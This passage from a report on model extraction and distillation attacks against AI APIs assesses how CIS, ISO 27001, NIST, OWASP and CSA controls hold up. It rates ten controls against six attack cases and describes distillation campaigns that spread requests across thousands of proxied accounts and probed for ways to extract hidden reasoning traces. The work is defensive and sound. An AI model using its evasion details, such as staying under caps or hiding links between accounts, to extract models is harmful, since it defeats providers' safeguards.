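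Some of the CIS advice is still useful against extraction. CIS recommends treating models like other software, with a register of versions and a policy for retiring them. It also says that outputs should be "reviewed, redacted, or minimized". A company could take "minimized" to include removing confidence scores, although CIS discusses outputs mainly as a way for sensitive data to leak.

CIS's guide to MCP, *Securing the Integration Protocol*, covers access in the most detail. It states that the server, never the model, must decide whether to allow a request. The server should tie each request to an identity, check that the access token is valid and covers the request, and grant the least privilege needed. These rules are meant for AI systems that call tools, but the car-parts firm could offer its model as such a tool, and its customers' agents would then send the photographs.

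CIS warns against treating a session number as proof of identity. The firm should therefore set its query limit by counting photographs per customer. If it counted them per session, a rival could get a new allowance by starting a new session.

CIS also advises companies to log identifiers and leave out sensitive content, which could make extraction harder to detect because a detector that compares queries needs some information about what they contained. The firm could compromise by storing a few measurements for each photograph, such as the model's confidence, and deleting the photograph itself.

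In July, CIS (2026) followed the guides with a workbook for version 8.1.2 of the Controls. A company can use this spreadsheet to assign safeguards to particular AI systems and track its progress on them. The workbook concentrates on inventories, the software supply chain and data protection, so a company that wants to track query limits or the detail in its models' answers may have to add its own rows.

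## Which controls would have stopped which attack

The table rates ten controls against the six attack cases. The ratings apply when the company sets each control at a level its ordinary customers can tolerate and the attacker knows about the control. "Raises cost" means the attacker needs more queries, accounts or money, or ends up with a worse copy. "Detects" means staff can notice the attack but still have to act to stop it. "Nothing" means the control has little or no effect on its own.

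| Control | BigML and Amazon, 2016 | Imitated classifiers | Exact weights of small networks | Last layer, 2024 | Distillation campaigns | Hidden reasoning, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models and endpoints | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Checking keys and passwords | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Encryption | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
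| Identity checks on customers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Raises cost | Raises cost |
| Checking the type and range of inputs | Raises cost | Nothing | Blocks | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Less detailed answers | Raises cost | Raises cost | Raises cost | Blocks | Raises cost | Nothing |
| Tying reasoning traces to their conversation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Raises cost | Blocks |
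| Query cap per account | Nothing | Raises cost | Raises cost | Raises cost | Raises cost | Nothing |
| Volume alarm per account | Nothing | Detects | Detects | Detects | Nothing | Nothing |
| Analysing queries across linked accounts | Detects (trees only) | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |

Only three of the 60 entries are "Blocks", and each has conditions. The 2024 attack on the last layer needed logit bias, so a company that removes logit bias altogether blocks the methods known at the time. OpenAI kept it, which left a slower and more expensive method open.

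Input checks block the attacks on small networks if the API accepts only ordinary image files, because those attacks need inputs that differ by tiny amounts. An API that takes prices or sensor readings can't be as strict, since honest customers may send numbers with many decimals.

Tying each trace to its conversation stops attackers from moving a stored trace into a new conversation. In OpenAI's test, nearly all such attacks failed against a newer model that had this and other defences.

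Returning less detailed answers helps in five of the six cases, more cases than any other preventive control, but the size of the effect varies widely. Withholding scores made logistic regression much harder to copy but barely affected the copies of BERT classifiers.

An inventory stops nothing by itself, but the company needs one to apply the other controls everywhere.

### Permitted users and permitted answers

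Access control blocks unauthorized users, but the people extracting a model are often authorized. Tramèr and colleagues used their own accounts in 2016, and OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission in advance. A rival who buys 60,000 predictions from an image service may also be a paying customer registered under a real name.

An access rule determines whether a customer may make a particular request. Each request in an extraction can pass, and the answers are permitted too. The harm comes from the whole collection of answers and from what the customer later does with it, on a computer the company can't see. Two customers could send the same 60,000 photographs, one to sort a catalogue and the other to train a copy of the model, and no rule about individual requests would distinguish them.

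The distillation campaigns are a partial exception. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude to Chinese companies, so the labs weren't allowed to use it, but their accounts looked legitimate. Better identity checks can therefore make those campaigns more expensive, although they would not have hindered the 2016 attacks. Anthropic now asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that don't provide it. This can catch accounts that looked ordinary when they were opened.

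Even a perfect identity check would not stop a lab that buys transcripts, as SenseTime did, because the user Anthropic might have checked is not the lab doing the distilling.

### How little each account has to send

Extraction can be hard to recognise by volume, because the traffic from each account can look modest even when a campaign makes millions of requests. The averages below use the request and account figures from Anthropic and from Japanese press coverage of OpenAI's investigation.

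| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 in total |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 a day |
| Zhipu, cleaning reasoning traces for 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 a day |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests for 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 a day |
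| Attempts to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning, 2 days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 in total |

The average for Zhipu is correct only if its 273 accounts sent all the requests, which Anthropic implies but doesn't state. A few accounts may also have been much busier than average, and a cap would catch those first.

None of these averages is clearly abnormal. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day reaches 670 requests in about ten weeks. Alibaba's 860 a day would be a lot for a person typing, but a coding agent that sends 200 requests per task would pass it on the fifth task. A small business whose app sends one request per visitor would pass it with 900 visitors a day. Moonshot's six a day and the four requests in the OpenAI campaign are well within what a casual user might send.

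If Anthropic had capped each account at 100 requests a day, Alibaba's 3,500 accounts could have sent at most 350,000 requests a day, 12% of their peak of about 3 million. Returning to that peak would have taken 30,000 accounts, and a single proxy network has run more than 20,000 at once. The cap would also have cut off a legitimate developer halfway through an agent's first task. To hinder the campaign against OpenAI, a cap would have had to be below two requests per account per day.

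OWASP's *Input threats*, part of the AI Exchange, gives an example in which an attack needs 10,000 queries and the company allows each account one a minute. The attack then takes about a week from one account. With 3,500 accounts, it would take about three minutes. OWASP warns that multiple accounts can defeat a per-account limit and recommends a second cap on total queries from all customers. That could work for a small service with steady traffic, but on a large one, honest customers would lose access along with the attackers whenever the total reached the cap.

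Security Arsenal, a security vendor, blames the distillation problem partly on rate limits that companies designed for billing. These limits mainly ensure that customers pay for what they use, so they would do little to stop a distiller who is willing to pay.

### Linking the accounts

The company therefore has to count requests by group of linked accounts as well as by individual account. If Alibaba's 3,500 accounts had shared 70 payment cards, 50 accounts to a card, each card would have paid for about 43,000 requests on the busiest day. That alone would be weak evidence of an attack, because an honest firm may put 50 developers on one card. An honest explanation would be much less likely if the 50 accounts also used the same network addresses, started and stopped together and sent nearly identical prompts.

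In one of the campaigns it reported in February, Anthropic found accounts linked by shared payment methods and synchronised traffic in identical patterns, according to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*. A typical prompt might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looked harmless until variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

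Attackers can hide some links between accounts more easily than others. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used virtual payment cards, disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. These measures make accounts harder to link by payment or network. But Alibaba also inserted the same instruction into every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. A search for that wording could have linked the accounts despite these measures.

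An attacker can also vary the wording. Another lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning, and then used the few techniques that worked in a larger attack. The test was itself a warning sign, because Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority of the requests, and few honest customers have thousands of requests rejected for trying to extract a model's reasoning.

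Timing is harder to disguise because a lab wants its data soon. After Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. If one group of accounts stops and another starts sending similar prompts soon afterwards, an analyst has good reason to investigate them together.

Counting requests by group would not be enough to catch the campaign against OpenAI, because even ten linked accounts sent only about 40 requests over two days. OpenAI would also need an extraction detector that examines what each request asks for. If the detector wrongly flagged one honest request in 1,000, a group of honest accounts that sent 40 requests would have only a 4% chance of getting any flags, so a group with ten flags would stand out.

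Linking accounts works only if the company can see the whole group. Anthropic says that proxy networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so part of a campaign may appear only in another company's logs. A company that bans everyone in a group because of one link will also sometimes ban innocent customers, since students at one university may share a network address and an honest developer may use the same proxy service as a distiller.

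### The dispute over the standards

Critics argue that the general standards don't cover attacks like these. A December 2025 article on The Hacker News said of CSF 2.0, ISO 27001 and the CIS Controls that "none of these frameworks provide specific guidance on AI attack vectors". The article, which the site labels as a partner's contribution, promotes training in AI security, so its author had a reason to stress the gap.

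One of the article's arguments also applies to model extraction, which it doesn't discuss. The article points out that integrity controls check for unauthorised changes, whereas someone who poisons a model's training data does so through an authorised training process. Extraction is similar because the attacker uses the API in an authorised way.

The article's examples are less convincing. It says that organisations that fully met the three standards were still breached in 2024 and 2025, but it names none of them and cites no audits. One example is a set of malicious software packages that leaked 2,349 passwords and keys, some of them for AI services. The general standards are meant to prevent this kind of theft, and stolen keys are one way distillers gain access.

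*Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), a Coalition for Secure AI paper with contributors from companies including Google, Amazon and IBM, reports that the rules in ordinary security monitoring software don't catch attempts at model extraction. It recommends that companies also track patterns in prompts, unusual usage and response times that might reveal an attack. The paper reviews frameworks from NIST, MITRE and OWASP, and an earlier draft by the Coalition lists CSF 2.0 among them. The paper doesn't assess ISO 27001 or the CIS Controls, so it supports only part of the critics' case.

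Defenders reply that the standards are general on purpose. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, written for the EU's cybersecurity agency, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) argue that AI is essentially software and that measures for securing software can carry over to it. They think standards such as ISO 27001 can reduce some of the risks if organisations also get specific guidance on applying them to AI. They acknowledge that the right measures depend on the particular system and that some areas are still too new to standardise fully. Extraction detectors, which have had limited testing so far, are an example.

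The first table gives each side some support. CIS already tells companies to check the size, type and range of inputs, which blocks one of the attacks even though the advice doesn't mention AI. A company could also justify removing logit bias under least privilege, and binding reasoning traces under the CSF's outcome on data in use, but only if it already knew about the attacks. A team that had never heard of the 2024 attack could apply least privilege to every employee and still offer customers both log-probabilities and logit bias.

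The critics' strongest point is that none of the three standards requires query caps. They are also right that the best-known controls do the least against these attacks. All three standards include checking keys and encrypting files, but every entry for those two controls in the table is "Nothing".

Only some of the specific guidance that Bezombes and colleagues called for is available. ISO/IEC 27090 partly fills the gap with advice on model stealing, but the CIS guides to AI don't highlight this attack. *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (NIST, 2025) organised the discussion of NIST's AI profile by CSF category. State of AI's *OWASP, NIST, and CSA on AI Coding Tool Security* gave mid-2026 as the expected date for the final version, but the profile is still a draft, and its most relevant entries don't mention extraction.

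### What the AI catalogues add

OWASP's AI Exchange is much more specific. It has an entry on model exfiltration, its term for copying a model through the model's answers, and it compares many of its controls with existing ISO standards.

| OWASP control | What the company does | Coverage in ISO standards, according to OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Model access control | Admits only known, authorised users and makes extra accounts harder to open | Full, in ISO 27002 |
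| Monitor use | Logs inputs, outputs and model versions, and looks for signs of attack | Full, but ISO 27002 gives no detail on AI attacks |
| Rate limit | Caps queries per user and in total | None in ISO 27002 |
| Anomalous input handling | Looks for inputs unlike the training data | None yet |
| Unwanted input series handling | Looks for patterns over many inputs, such as systematic coverage of every possibility | None yet |
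| Obscure confidence | Rounds or removes scores | None yet |

OWASP judges that ISO 27002 fully covers access control, but access control has little effect on someone with a valid account. The controls it finds missing are mostly those that would hinder or detect such a person. OWASP is too strict about confidence scores, because a company can justify removing them under ISO 27001's data masking control. Some of its "None yet" judgements may be out of date now that ISO/IEC 27090 exists.

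The entry on model exfiltration recommends the first five controls in the table but leaves out obscuring confidence, although OWASP says this control makes models harder to copy. A company that read only that entry could miss one of the most useful measures against the 2016 attacks.

OWASP also recommends watermarking, but warns that it is weaker evidence against a copy trained on the model's answers than against a stolen model file. A typical watermark is a secret response to unusual inputs, and an attacker who never sends those inputs won't copy the response. Krishna and colleagues tested a version that avoids this problem by giving wrong answers to some of the attacker's own queries.

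According to OWASP, a model that allows intensive use is hard to protect even if a company adopts every control on its list, because the main sign of copying is heavy and varied use, which may be innocent.

The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, is broader. Its first version has 243 controls in 18 areas, from audits to encryption. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives separate advice to companies that develop and distribute models. It calls for an independent assessment at least once a year by people with AI expertise, including simulated attacks where relevant. A model company could reasonably ask the assessors to try to copy its model.

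Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* estimates that NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue covers 74.4% of the matrix on average. The gaps it lists include rate limits for AI services, protection of the endpoints that answer queries, and tests that attempt model extraction. Since SP 800-53 is far more detailed than the CSF, the CSF probably lacks these too.

The average is a poor measure of protection against extraction because it gives every control equal weight. Encryption and its keys account for 21 of the 243 controls, so good coverage of key storage can offset a missing rate limit in the average. Some of the explanations also don't match their controls. The entry for "AI Sandboxing" covers simulated attacks, and the entry for "API Security" covers inputs designed to fool a model. The comparison is useful for finding possible gaps, but a company should check each gap against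 the matrix itself.

A company that holds an ISO 27001 certificate can add the missing controls to its Statement of Applicability without starting again. Huang notes that the AICM includes a mapping to ISO 27001, which should make this easier.

### Whether adopting a standard reduces extraction

No published study appears to have measured whether companies that adopt CSF 2.0, ISO 27001 or the CIS Controls suffer less model extraction. The closest work examines what standards contain. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) audits three AI standards documents line by line to assess how well they protect against AI-specific threats: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data-protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, and ALTAI, a European checklist for trustworthy AI. The audit found 136 security concerns, including vague specifications and controls that would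 be difficult to enforce. It doesn't cover the three general security standards named above, and a flaw in a document doesn't show how often companies that follow it have a model extracted.

The available measurements cover single controls or one company's set of defences. Researchers have measured how rounding an API's scores affects an attack, and OpenAI has tested its protection of reasoning traces. Neither result shows how much certification protects a model, because two certified companies' APIs may return very different amounts of information.

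Comparing the number of attacks at companies with and without a certificate would be misleading. Companies with valuable models have more reason to get certified and also attract more attackers. Those with better monitoring would report more extraction because they notice more of it. A fairer test would have the same hired team try to copy similar models through different companies' APIs, with the same budget for each, and record the fidelity of each copy. Researchers could then compare companies that follow a standard with those that don't.
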